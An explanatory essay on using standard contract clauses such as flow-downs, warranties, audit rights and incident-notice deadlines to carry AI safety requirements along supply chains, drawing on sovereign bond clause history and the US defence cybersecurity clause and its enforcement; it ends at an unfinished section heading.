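# Standard contract clauses as a channel for AI safety requirements

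## How a contract clause passes a duty from one firm to the next

A standard clause is a contract term that firms reuse in nearly the same words across many deals. Such terms make up much of any commercial contract, covering matters such as payment, confidentiality, insurance or where the parties will settle disputes. Some set safety requirements. A buyer of software may require its supplier to test the product or to report security incidents within a fixed time, and the supplier may then have to demand the same of its own suppliers. A requirement can therefore reach a firm that no safety law covers and that has never dealt with the buyer.

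AI products come out of long chains of firms, so such clauses can appear in many contracts. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 providers of large models and found about 9,700 organisations tied to them or to one another by supply, investment, partnership and other relationships. When one organisation sells or licenses something to another, there is normally a contract, which can impose a safety requirement or loosen a safety limit.

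### One chain, three contracts

In a hypothetical supply chain, a developer trains a language model, a cloud reseller sells access to it, an integrator uses it to build a tool that drafts discharge letters from patients' records, and a hospital buys the tool. The developer has a contract with the reseller, the reseller with the integrator, and the integrator with the hospital, but the hospital has no contract with the developer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes real AI supply chains with a similar structure. Developers know their models' failure modes but not how customers will use the models, while users know the use but may not know the failure modes.

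Suppose the hospital wants tests of the model before every update, and notice of any safety incident within 72 hours. Its lawyers can copy a *model clause*, a term that a public body or association publishes for others to use, usually voluntarily. For example, the *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) from HHS, the US health department, offer optional wording for contracts between hospitals and the vendors that handle patient data for them. The integrator sends over its *boilerplate*, standard clauses that the parties to a deal seldom negotiate. The two sets of terms may conflict, with one requiring notice within 72 hours and the other within a "reasonable time". An *order of precedence* sets which document takes priority.

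The promise about testing can be strong or weak. A *warranty* is a contractual promise that something is or will be true, with a remedy if it is not; here the integrator might warrant that the model passed a named set of tests. The only evidence for it may be a *self-attestation*, a firm's own statement that it complies, with no outside check. An *audit right* is stronger because it lets the hospital inspect or test the integrator's records or systems. Under an *indemnity*, the integrator promises to cover the hospital's losses from a named kind of claim, such as a patient's lawsuit. A *liability cap* limits how much one party can have to pay the other under the contract. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) lists eleven kinds of priority provision for AI contracts, including testing information, audit rights, model updates, subcontracting and incident notification, which suggests how much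 a careful buyer might ask for.

Terms also come down the chain from the developer. Its *usage policy* lists forbidden uses and is binding through its licence or terms of service. The policy might, for example, forbid sending a letter that no doctor has read. An *any lawful use term* lets the buyer use the system for anything the law permits, even if the vendor's usage policy forbids it. Under such a term, the hospital could send letters without a doctor reading them wherever the law allowed.

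The hospital's insurer and the patient are both outside the chain of supply contracts. The insurer's policy may contain an *exclusion*, wording that removes a kind of loss from cover, such as harm from machine-written medical text. The patient has no contract with any of the suppliers. She could be made a *third-party beneficiary*, someone outside a contract who has a right to enforce part of it, but few suppliers have a reason to offer her that right.

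### Who drafts the text, and what refusal costs

Clauses that bear on safety reach firms through four channels: procurement, licences, insurance and dispute agreements.

In procurement, a large enough buyer drafts the contract, and a supplier that refuses its terms loses the sale. The US federal government committed about $793 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2025, according to *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025* (2026) by the GAO, the audit office of Congress. Some of its clauses also bind subcontractors, and the law firm Sheppard Mullin sees little room to negotiate them because firms that want the government's business must accept them. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) point to private buyers with similar bargaining power, such as Walmart and Apple, whose purchasing rules shape their suppliers' labour and environmental practices.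 They add that the cost of meeting a large buyer's standards can keep smaller competitors out. A single hospital lacks that bargaining power and may have to accept the integrator's terms or look for another product.

With licences, the developer, at the other end of the chain, writes the usage policy, and each firm below must accept it to use the model.

An insurer can contract with any firm in the chain, though it is not itself a link. Tomei and colleagues describe how insurers can influence AI firms through price, underwriting standards (what an applicant must show to get cover) and exclusions. A firm that will not meet the terms pays more or goes uninsured. In their case study of insurance changing conduct, owners of commercial buildings fitted new roofs as premiums rose. Rising prices prompted the change, so the case only indirectly supports the idea that a policy's wording can change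 conduct.

Dispute agreements determine who will hear a dispute, often a private arbitrator instead of a court. An employer or a mass-market provider usually drafts them, and a worker or customer who refuses to sign doesn't get the job or the service. The restaurant chain in the U.S. Supreme Court case *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002) had every employee sign one. Such an agreement affects who decides whether someone broke a duty that comes from elsewhere, but it doesn't create any safety duty itself.

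### Why the duty has to travel link by link

A contract normally binds only the parties who made it, and only they can enforce it, a rule lawyers call privity. In the Waffle House case, a dismissed worker had agreed to arbitrate, but the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, still sued his employer in court. The agency had not signed the agreement, and the Supreme Court wrote that "a contract cannot bind a nonparty". An article from the State Bar of Michigan treats this as one of the two grounds for the decision.

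A contract's rights, like its duties, generally extend only to the parties. In *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that public hospitals and clinics could not sue drug makers under pricing agreements between the makers and the government, even though the price ceilings existed for those hospitals' and clinics' benefit. There are exceptions, and English law has since 1999 let outsiders enforce some terms made for their benefit.

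So the hospital in the example cannot hold the developer to a 72-hour notice that only the integrator has promised. The usual solution is a *flow-down* clause, which requires a contractor to put the same clause into its contracts with its own suppliers. The contractor must both report incidents and pass on the whole clause, including the duty to pass it on. If the drafter leaves out that last part, the clause stops at the contractor's own suppliers.

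In the HHS sample contract, the vendor agrees to report improper uses of patient data and to ensure that subcontractors who handle the data "agree to the same restrictions, conditions, and requirements". A subcontractor that hires another firm must then get the same agreement from it. US government subcontracts can pass on duties by copying clauses almost unchanged. Sheppard Mullin reproduces a passage that adopts the government's clauses and redefines "Contractor" to mean the subcontractor. Centre Law Group's *Pass-Through Claims and Subcontractor Risk* warns that broad flow-down language brings in notice deadlines that subcontractors never tracked, and that the boards hearing such disputes routinely enforce those deadlines as written.

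Each promise binds only two neighbours in the chain, so the government has no contract with the subcontractors. JD Supra's *Flow-Down Clauses Best Practices* explains that if an official finds a violation, the government looks only to the prime contractor, the firm it signed with. A prime contractor that failed to pass the clause down is responsible for its subcontractor's lapse, so it has good reason to include the clause in its subcontracts. Likewise, under the section on subcontractor's rights in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for federal buying, a subcontractor has no contractual rights against the government when the government ends the prime contract. The subcontractor may have some rights against the firm that hired it.

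The reseller is probably the weak point in the hospital's chain. It has separate contracts with the hospital and the developer, and it may have accepted the developer's standard terms long before any hospital asked for a notice clause. An order of precedence can't resolve a mismatch between the two contracts, because it only ranks documents within a single deal. If the reseller accepts the hospital's clause anyway, it must give the hospital notice even though the developer has no duty to notify the reseller.

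### What three links do to time and money

Suppose now that every firm did copy the clause faithfully. The numbers that follow are invented.

Each contract gives the supplier 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when that supplier learns of it. If the developer finds a fault and tells the reseller at the end of the third day, the reseller's 72 hours begin only then, and the integrator's begin when the reseller's notice arrives. The hospital may not hear until the ninth day, even if every firm meets its deadline. A drafter can fix this by counting every deadline from the developer's discovery, or by giving each firm 24 hours.

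Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a vendor has up to 60 days from discovering a breach of patient data to tell the hospital. The hospital's deadline for telling patients generally runs from the vendor's notice, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) points out, so a shorter vendor deadline in the contract can mean patients hear sooner. The sample contract from the US Department of Health and Human Services includes a bracketed space for a stricter deadline.

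The amount a firm can recover shrinks with each step up the chain, while the time involved grows with each step down. Suppose a fault costs the hospital $10 million and each firm has a good claim against the next one up. If liability caps apply, the hospital might recover at most $2 million from the integrator, the integrator at most $1 million from the reseller, and the reseller at most $0.5 million from the developer.

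| | Loss or payment owed | Recovers from the next firm up | Bears | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $10m | $2m | $8m | 80% |
| Integrator | $2m | $1m | $1m | 10% |
| Reseller | $1m | $0.5m | $0.5m | 5% |
| Developer | $0.5m | nothing | $0.5m | 5% |

At each link, the firm facing a claim pays the smaller of the claimant's own loss and the cap. The developer therefore never pays more than the lowest cap on the chain. Raising the developer's cap to $50 million would change little because the reseller has lost only $1 million. The developer would pay that $1 million, and the hospital would still bear $8 million. Only the integrator's cap matters to the hospital, and the integrator may be the firm least able to pay. Reed and colleagues note that firms that adapt models for particular uses are often smaller and less technically capable than developers.

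The caps also affect who has a reason to prevent the fault. If the developer could remove a 10% yearly chance of this loss, the four organisations together would save an average of $1 million a year, but the developer would save only $50,000 in contract payments. Avoiding reputational damage and lawsuits outside the contract may add to the developer's savings, and caps in real AI contracts may be higher or lower.

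### Four questions about any clause

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a contract contains the clause. Cen and colleagues built their map from more than 13,000 public documents, such as news articles, press releases and company blogs, and they caution that these omit private deals. Even when a press release announces a deal, it is a poor guide to the contract's wording.

A developer that signs the clause may run all of the promised tests, some of them, or none. Even if it runs them all, the clause may not be the reason, because the developer may have always tested its updates. To tell whether the clause made a difference, we would need to know what the developer did before it signed, or what similar firms do without the clause.

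A breach may be hard to detect. Reed and colleagues doubt that a buyer of AI can see far up its supply chain, because suppliers keep knowledge of risks to themselves, mostly for commercial confidentiality, and some failures arise only when several firms' components meet. The buyer could in theory contract for the information, but it would have to know what to ask for. The HHS sample has a related problem, because the vendor must report incidents "of which it becomes aware" and so has less to report if it looks less. For breaches of patient data, HIPAA reduces this problem by treating the vendor as knowing whatever reasonable diligence would have revealed. An AI incident clause with no such law behind it has the same problem unless the drafter fixes it.

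A firm that has a remedy may be reluctant to use it. The HHS sample lets the hospital end the contract if the vendor violates a material term, but doing so would disrupt a hospital that relies on the tool every day. An integrator whose whole product depends on one developer's model has a similar reason to overlook a late notice. The patient has the most at stake but usually has no remedy under the contract.

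### In what sense this happens "without legislation"

The developer in the example must test its model because it signed a contract that requires testing, and the hospital could ask for this without a statute. Contractual promises still depend on the state, since they are worth something because a court will ultimately enforce them or an arbitrator's award based on them.

Courts are often not the only force behind a clause. According to *340B Providers Cannot Sue for Overcharges, U.S. Supreme Court Rules* (2011) from 340B Employed, the hospitals that lost the Astra case still had some hope of redress through actions that others might bring under the False Claims Act, the US statute against defrauding the government. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms to have their outsourcing suppliers agree to disclose developments that could impair the service, cooperate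 with the regulator, and give access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that suppliers responded by offering special terms for financial customers, which brought the suppliers indirectly within the regulatory system. They expect suppliers to resist such terms for AI agents that act on their own, because the main risk is so hard to predict.

The HHS sample relies least on contract alone. Its exact wording is optional, but HIPAA requires a written agreement and lists ten things it must contain, and vendors are directly liable under the law for misusing patient data. When a vendor handles that data properly, it is hard to know how much the clause contributed.

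*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* notes that a contract can divide tasks, information rights and liability between the parties, but it cannot change the legal role that the facts and the AI Act give a firm.

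## How a clause becomes standard

A notice clause in one hospital's contract covers one chain of suppliers and reaches the rest of the industry only if other buyers copy it. The best measurements of how lawyers copy clauses come from finance, where many contracts are public, and in particular from a 2003 change in government bonds. A clause that almost no borrower under New York law had used became standard there within a few years.

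### The clause and the problem it addresses

A government that borrows abroad often sells one bond issue to hundreds of investors, under a contract normally governed by New York or English law. A bankruptcy court can reduce a company's debts but not a government's, so a government that can't pay has to ask its bondholders to accept less money or later payment.

Until 2003, nearly all bonds governed by New York law required every holder to agree before the payment terms could change. Suppose a government owes $1 billion on a bond and offers 60 cents on the dollar, and the holders of $950 million accept. The holders of the other $50 million can still sue for full payment, and investors who expect this have less reason to accept the offer. A *collective action clause* lets a set majority, typically the holders of 75% of the debt, change the payment terms for everyone, including those who voted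 against.

### Three stages in twenty years of bonds

Choi, Gulati and Posner (2012), in *The Dynamics of Contract Evolution*, traced the change through more than 700 bond issues that about 75 states sold between January 1990 and July 2011. They took the terms mostly from the documents given to investors. For about 30 bonds they also had the contract, and the provisions they studied matched those documents exactly.

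They coded each bond on five points: the vote needed to change payment terms, the vote needed to change other terms, whether the government could vote bonds it owned or controlled, whether bondholders had to meet, and whether one vote could cover several bond issues. They treated each combination as a "model" and named it after the first country to use it. The last row below adds up their figures for every model that let a majority change payment terms.

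| New York-law bonds | 1990–94 | 1995–2001 | 2002–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues counted | 35 | 137 | 284 |
| Ireland 1967 model (payment terms need unanimity) | 80% | 86% | 17% |
| Mexico 2003 model (payment terms need 75%) | none | none | 55% |
| All majority models | 3% | 6% | about 80% |

No new model appeared in the calm years from 1990 to 1994. Indonesia had used a majority clause but had gone back to the Irish model by the end of the period.

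Mexico's debt crisis followed in 1995, the Asian financial crisis in 1997–98 and Argentina's default in late 2001. The first two ended in large official bailouts, and critics began to blame the unanimity rule for making such rescues necessary. The Irish model's share still rose slightly, and only four borrowers tried something new. Kazakhstan set the vote needed to change payment terms at 75% and Egypt at 85%, Qatar borrowed a version common in English-law bonds, and Bosnia kept unanimity but barred itself from voting its own bonds. All four were in the bottom quarter of issuers by number of deals, and their law firms were in the bottom quarter of law firms. Choi and colleagues suggest that a minor firm can win business by offering something different, while a leading firm has no reason to risk its position when clients already come to it for the existing form.

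In 2003 the leading law firms switched to majority clauses. Mexico, Brazil, Turkey and Uruguay, all among the most frequent issuers, each introduced a new majority model that year. Cleary Gottlieb, the busiest law firm for borrowers, and Sullivan & Cromwell, the busiest for underwriters, advised on Mexico's model, which became the standard. The four countries used voting thresholds that Kazakhstan and Egypt had already tried, and added only secondary terms. The share of bonds using Mexico's model rose slowly at first, then steeply, and then levelled off. Researchers often find this S-shaped curve when they study how new products spread.

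Official pressure had built up by then. In 2002 the International Monetary Fund proposed a bankruptcy court for governments, a more drastic alternative to the collective action clauses about which the finance ministries of Mexico and Brazil had been openly sceptical. The US Treasury endorsed the clauses, and an international group of officials released draft wording. Choi and colleagues think these moves, on top of three crises, convinced the market that some majority clause was coming and that the remaining question was whose version it would be.

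Choi and colleagues also looked at English-law bonds, where majority clauses were already normal and the crises had less effect. The leading English model fell from 91% of issues in the second period to 13% in the third, but no single successor replaced it. By 2011 the top two models had 30% and 28%, and both large and small players had introduced new wording throughout. Choi and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that outside pressure matters in getting leading firms to change. This evidence is fairly weak because English-law bonds also lacked the problem the pressure was meant to solve.

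The evidence for this pattern has other limits. The finding that marginal firms experiment first is based on four borrowers. The rankings count deals over the whole period to 2011, so a firm could rank as a leader partly because the new clause won it business. Because the crises and the official campaign overlapped, the data can't show whether either would have been enough alone.

### Why firms keep a clause that they would not choose

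The usual explanation for why boilerplate persists comes from Marcel Kahan and Michael Klausner's *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting* (1997). A familiar clause has value apart from its merits. Lawyers and judges have handled it before, so its meaning is fairly certain. Economists call this benefit a *learning effect*. A *network effect* is the further benefit of using a clause that others use now or will use later, because their disputes will keep settling what the words mean and investors won't need to study them again. A firm may therefore keep a clause that it thinks is inferior.

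This can produce a tipping point, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a new clause is better than the old one by 2 points, and any clause gains up to 10 points from common use, in proportion to its share of the market. When 10% of firms use the new clause, it is worth 3 points and the old one 9. At 40% they tie at 6, so a firm gains by switching only when the new clause's share is above 40%. Because a contract may last for years, the share that firms expect matters as well as today's share. A believable signal that everyone is about to switch could therefore tip the market even if no firm has switched yet.

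The account also explains why few firms want to go first. The first user bears the risk that a court will misread the new wording, and if the clause works, competitors can copy it for free. Kahan and Klausner predicted that firms handling many deals would lead changes in corporate bonds because they have the scale to establish a new standard, and their data supported this. The government bonds fit that prediction only after 2002; before then, the experiments came from marginal players.

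A harder test is the *pari passu* clause, a short promise that a bond will rank equally with the borrower's other debts. In 2000 a Brussels court read it to mean that Peru could not pay its other bondholders without also paying a fund that had refused to join its debt restructuring. That reading would give any holdout strong leverage over the borrower. According to the standard theory of contract drafting, lawyers should have responded by adding a sentence to say what the clause meant. Gulati and Scott found in *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* that over 90% of the contracts issued afterwards contained no attempt to clarify it.

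They conclude that no existing theory of stickiness explains this, and they blame how large law firms work. These firms depend on a high volume of deals, which creates conflicts of interest that discourage changes to the form. The lawyers who draft the contracts mostly don't see those conflicts. Many also repeat stories about the clause's origin, although its original meaning has been lost.

Network effects may still partly explain why standard wording persists. Jennejohn, Nyarko and Talley point out in *Contractual Evolution* (2022) that unusual wording may make the other side suspect a hidden problem, so proposing even a clarification carries some risk. They also describe how, across several studies of government bonds, the market hesitates for months or years after a court interprets a clause in a surprising way. New wording then spreads only when something coordinates the change, such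 as a trade association or a series of meetings among the main participants.

The best evidence for coordination is a comparison they cite between two markets hit by the same shock. A new term began to appear almost at once in purchases of privately held companies, where relatively few participants do the deals, but it spread much more gradually in corporate bonds, where participants are many and scattered. Lawyers' habits alone don't easily explain why one market moved so much faster.

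### What the drafters said they were doing

Counting clauses shows when a change happened and who made it, but not what the drafters wanted from it. *Public Symbol in Private Contract* (Gelpern and Gulati, 2006) draws on more than 100 interviews with investors, lawyers, economists and officials about the 2003 change. Many interviewees had publicly called the clauses a milestone, and several claimed to have created them. In private, very few thought the clauses would do much in a debt crisis, and many weren't sure how they would work.

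Some of them took part to show commitment to a new way of handling crises, some to win political favour, and others to build a reputation in the market. These reasons had little to do with outvoting holdouts. In a later article, *The wonder-clause*, Gelpern and Gulati (2013) describe the drafters' reasons as contradictory. They conclude that the clauses had worked more as a symbol than as a technique, and that their main early success was to head off the bankruptcy court.

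The interviews cast some doubt on the tipping-point account. Choi and colleagues cite them as evidence that Mexico and the other early movers acted because they saw that change was inevitable and wanted to set the standard themselves. But Gelpern and Gulati report that no early mover admitted to expecting a market-wide shift, and that all of them feared investors would penalise their country for going first. This doesn't rule out the tipping-point account, because people may misremember their motives or make them sound better.

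They also make clearer what official pressure involved. Finance officials kept asking for the clauses in summit statements and speeches for nearly a decade. Rich countries' governments do not appear to have threatened or paid anyone, and financial regulators refused to require the clauses.

The clause wasn't new, either. In *A People's History of Collective Action Clauses* (2013), Weidemaier and Gulati found versions in government bonds going back decades, and one kind going back nearly a century. In some past restructurings, the parties negotiated at length without anyone seeming to notice that the bonds already let a majority change the terms. This is the clearest reason in the bond research not to assume that a clause affects what people do just because it is in the contract.

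In 2010, during the euro area's own debt crisis, its governments announced that all their new bonds would contain identical collective action clauses. Gelpern and Gulati argue that most European government debt was already easy to restructure, and that the clauses could even make it harder. The clause was an obvious thing for officials to ask for because it had already succeeded in another market.

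### Mergers, loans and software licences

In other kinds of contract, clauses do not always follow an S-curve. Jennejohn and colleagues coded 2,141 agreements for mergers worth more than $100 million, signed between 2000 and 2020, and tracked several terms across them. Some terms spread in a way that suggests well-informed lawyers were fitting the contract to the client. Others look more like copying, and some show a mixture, in which a shock disrupts an old practice and prompts new drafting. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because they compared the patterns with simulations by eye.

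One of their cases concerns the clause that lets a buyer withdraw if something severely harms the target company before the deal closes. Sellers list exceptions, which are events that don't give the buyer this right. Hardly any agreement listed pandemics before the swine flu outbreak of 2009. The exception then gradually became more common, and in 2020 it appeared in over a third of deals. The luxury group LVMH had agreed in 2019 to buy the jeweller Tiffany for $16.2 billion under a contract whose exceptions didn't mention disease. When Covid-19 closed the shops, LVMH argued that it could withdraw, and the two sides eventually settled on a lower price. The standard wording still left out pandemics ten years after swine flu had given lawyers a reason to add them.

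Their simulations also suggest that publicity can affect how quickly a new term spreads. Each law firm in the model learns from its own deals whether the term is worth having. Adoption of a worthwhile term jumped when the researchers let every firm see accurate figures on what the others had done, but misleading figures delayed it. In the real market, the American Bar Association provides this kind of information through its regular surveys of merger terms.

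Copying doesn't always make contracts uniform. In *The Inefficient Evolution of Merger Agreements*, Anderson and Manns analyzed the text of 12,000 merger agreements from a twenty-year period to find the earlier agreement each was based on. They argue that lawyers make edits to the inherited wording that do little for the client.

In loans to heavily indebted companies, new terms can spread much faster than they did in government bonds. For *Precedent Terms*, Buccola and Hoffman interviewed 20 lawyers, investors and other professionals in that market. About 100 terms in a typical loan are negotiable, but most interviewees thought few of them affected the interest rate. One such term limits how much more interest the borrower can offer on later loans without also raising the rate on the first. Lenders fight over the size of that margin, but nobody can say what a slightly larger one is worth.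 An investment chief with a background in applied mathematics had tried to build such terms into his pricing models and failed.

When the price doesn't reflect a term, the two sides argue from recent deals, usually the last three to five. A lawyer who accepted a term last month finds it hard to explain why this client should refuse it. Buccola and Hoffman call terms settled this way *precedent terms*, to distinguish them from boilerplate and from terms that the price does reflect. One borrower's lawyer recalled putting new terms into a deal and finding that "literally two weeks later, every deal on the market looked like" that one. The private equity firms that own many of the borrowers often write the first draft, and the terms have drifted in their favour. Twenty interviews in one market can't show how common precedent terms are elsewhere, though Buccola and Hoffman expect to find them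 in many kinds of deal.

A deadline for reporting AI incidents looks like a term of this kind. A hospital and its supplier both care whether it is 24 hours or 72, but neither could put a price on the difference. If the loan market is a guide, the hospital's best argument would be a few recent contracts in which similar suppliers agreed to 24 hours. The supplier would have the same reason to collect contracts with a 72-hour deadline.

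In *Set in Stone?* (2013), Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and Robert Taylor studied consumer software licences, which are offered on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. According to Choi and colleagues' summary, the language changed more often than earlier studies of financial contracts had found, and the new terms tended to come from younger, larger and faster-growing firms. Only the firm has a lawyer in such deals, so it can change the wording without having to persuade the other side.

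### When a clause is likely to spread

This research suggests that a clause is more likely to become standard if someone has already used the wording in a real deal and nothing went wrong. Hardly anyone noticed Kazakhstan's clause in 1997, but by 2003 larger borrowers could see from it that a bond with a 75% vote would sell. A model clause that no firm has yet signed lacks that advantage, even if a public body has drafted it well.

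A crisis gives lawyers a reason to reconsider the old wording, but that often isn't enough to change it. The unanimity rule survived the crises in Mexico and Asia, and the pari passu clause survived a court decision that alarmed the whole market. Lawyers seem to change the wording when they have reason to think others will too. In 2003, officials' persistent requests and the prospect of a bankruptcy court if the market did nothing may have given them that reason. Where a few firms do most of the drafting, as in purchases of private companies, they can change the wording without much outside help.

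Nothing in this list requires the clause to work. The lawyers in Buccola and Hoffman's study copied terms whose value they couldn't estimate, and many of the people who spread collective action clauses doubted that the clauses mattered. A useless safety clause could spread the same way, and so could a clause that removes a safeguard.

AI contracts differ from bonds in ways that could make a clause become standard faster or more slowly. Some terms have already spread quickly, such as AI vendors' copyright indemnities and the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term. A developer that changes its standard terms can quickly reach every firm that uses its models, which is closer to the software licences than to the bonds. A clause that a buyer wants is harder to make standard, because it has to be accepted in one negotiation after another.

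Most AI contracts are also private. A lawyer drafting a bond can read last month's bonds, and many large merger agreements are on file with the US securities regulator. A hospital usually can't see what terms other hospitals got from the same supplier, so it is harder to copy a good clause or argue that everyone else has it. This privacy also makes adoption harder to measure, and nobody can yet chart it as they can for Mexico's model. Network effects may be weaker too. Investors want the bonds they trade to be alike, but nobody trades a hospital's software contract, so a buyer gives up less by using unusual wording.

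The largest difference is probably cost. A collective action clause costs a government almost nothing unless it gets into financial trouble, and officials first presented the idea as a harmless, minor reform. A promise to test a model before every update costs money each time, so firms have more reason to resist it, or to sign it and then do less than it requires. The bond research provides little evidence about the risk of noncompliance, because borrowers had hardly ever used the clauses when they spread in 2003.

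## The US defence cybersecurity clause

Better evidence on firms that sign a promise and then break it comes from the US Defense Department (now also called the Department of War). Since 2016, nearly all of its contracts have included a cybersecurity clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, from the department's supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The clause requires contractors to protect certain unclassified data, report cyber incidents within 72 hours and pass the same duties to their suppliers. For most of the decade after 2016, the department largely took contractors' word that they complied.

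### What a contractor promises

The clause protects sensitive information that isn't classified, which officials call *controlled unclassified information*. *Subpart 204.73* of the defence regulations lists engineering drawings, technical manuals and source code as examples of technical information. The final rule (Federal Register, 2016) extended the clause to every category of controlled unclassified information. Only contracts solely for off-the-shelf products are exempt, according to *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* by ND-ISAC, an industry group that shares news of cyber threats.

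*252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) requires contractors to provide "adequate security", defined as measures "commensurate with the consequences and probability of loss, misuse, or unauthorized access". That definition would be hard to enforce alone, so the clause also refers to NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, including two-factor login, staff training and monitoring for risks. Contractors had until the end of 2017 to meet them.

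A contractor that discovers a cyber incident has 72 hours to report it to the department, the same limit as in the US civilian government's AI clause. It must also hand over any malicious software it isolates, keep copies of the affected systems for 90 days and let the department examine them on request.

The flow-down duty requires the contractor to copy the whole clause, including the flow-down paragraph, into any subcontract that involves the protected information or provides support critical to military operations. A subcontractor reports an incident directly to the department and gives the report number to the firm above it, which passes the number up to the prime contractor. Direct reporting avoids the nine-day delay in the hospital example, although the reporting period still starts only when a firm discovers the incident.

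### How contractors score themselves

Since late 2020, contractors that handle this information have had to post a score in a government database. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five points for each requirement it hasn't met, depending on how much harm the gap could do. A firm that misses ten requirements could therefore score between 60 and 100. The lowest possible score is −203. A firm with no written security plan for its system can't calculate a score.

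The department can send its own assessors, but most scores are self-attested. Until recently the rules set no minimum score, and a contractor needed only a score on file and a date by which it expected to reach 110.

### What official checks and vendor surveys found

Official checks found that many contractors had not done what they promised. In 2019 the department's Inspector General found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Three years later the Inspector General reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, a July 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

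Ten firms are too few to estimate a violation rate for an industry that GAO puts at about 200,000 companies, and a firm could be in violation for missing one requirement or fifty. The results do show that a signed clause was poor evidence of compliance. The clause may still have had an effect, because the firms might have had even weaker security without it. The number of missing controls also doesn't show whether contractors lost less data.

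Vendors' surveys suggest the same but deserve less weight. In October 2025 the security company CyberSheath reported that only 1% of defence contractors felt fully prepared for an outside audit (cited in Poireault, 2026, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*). *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) describes contractors doubting their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a similar gap in two surveys, one by CyberSheath and one by Kiteworks. Both companies sell security products or services to the kind of firm they surveyed, so they benefit when contractors worry. Also, a firm that feels unprepared for an audit might still pass it.

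### How the False Claims Act punishes a false score

The department can withhold payment or end a contract, but first it has to learn of the breach. The False Claims Act gives insiders a reason to report breaches. A firm that knowingly makes a false statement to get government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a firm can't protect itself by not checking.

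A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf. The case stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. The whistleblower usually gets 15–25% of the money recovered if the department takes over the case, and 25–30% if it doesn't.

Three settlements from 2025 show how this works. The facts are as the Justice Department described them, and none of the cases reached trial.

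MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company, had contracts with the Army and the Air Force that required it to meet NIST SP 800-171. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. The company didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. A whistleblower had sued by then. In March 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received $851,000.

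The Georgia Tech case began when two former members of the university's cybersecurity team alleged that a laboratory doing cyber-defence research for the Pentagon had gone without antivirus software for years. In December 2020 the university had also reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system, although it had no such system. The Justice Department took over the case in 2024. Georgia Tech contested it, saying that there had been no breach and that the research wasn't confidential. In September 2025 the university's contracting arm settled for $875,000, and the two whistleblowers shared $201,250.

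Aero Turbine, a California company that maintains aircraft engines, had an Air Force contract with the same security requirements. It hadn't implemented some of them, and it had given a software company in Egypt unauthorised access to files. Aero Turbine and its private equity owner disclosed the problems themselves, with no whistleblower involved, and cooperated. They paid $1.75 million in July 2025.

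In the first two cases, the numerical score made the falsehood fairly easy to show. A vaguer promise of good security would have left more room for argument. But the Act only works if someone who knows the truth is willing to report it, and we can't infer from a handful of settlements how many false scores went unreported.

The government can also weaken its own case if it keeps paying contractors it knows are behind on security, because the false statement has to matter to the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court treated full payment despite actual knowledge of a violation as very strong evidence that the violation didn't matter to that decision.

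### Why the department added outside certification

After the 2019 findings, and under instructions from Congress, the department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It is mostly a way to check existing promises. Contractors objected to the cost and complexity of the first version, and the department finished a simpler one in 2024. GAO describes three levels:

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who checks |
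|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or, if the information is defence-related, an outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical of that information | 110 plus 24 | Government assessors, every three years |

At every level, the contractor must also affirm each year that it still complies.

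CMMC entered contracts on 10 November 2025 through a separate clause, DFARS 252.204-7021. The contracting officer fills in the required level, and subcontractors must also submit their self-assessment results and affirmations (Federal Register, 2025). In this first phase, contractors could still assess themselves. The second phase, due on 10 November 2026, would have required many of them to pass an outside assessment before they could compete for a contract. Assessors examine policies and technical records, interview employees and test some of the security measures, according to CSIS. Two more phases would have extended the programme to all covered contracts by November 2028.

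There were too few assessors from the start. GAO counted 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. Poireault reports that the department expected roughly 80,000 companies to need outside assessment. If each company needed a new certificate every three years, each firm would have to complete about 290 assessments a year, more than one every working day. Demand would have started lower, because the requirement applied only as contracts came up. Even so, experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the department needed thousands of assessors.

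Officials told GAO that they could waive the assessment requirement if problems arose. GAO replied that waivers wouldn't fix a shortage, and that using them often could defeat the programme's purpose. It recommended that the department plan for outside risks such as this one, and the department agreed.

The department also had trouble vetting the assessors. A 2025 audit by its Inspector General, covered in Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026), concluded that the department had not effectively carried out its procedures for checking that assessment firms were eligible. Among other things, the Inspector General recommended that the programme's accreditation body examine employment records to confirm that the firms employed the certified staff they needed.

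### The dispute over cost

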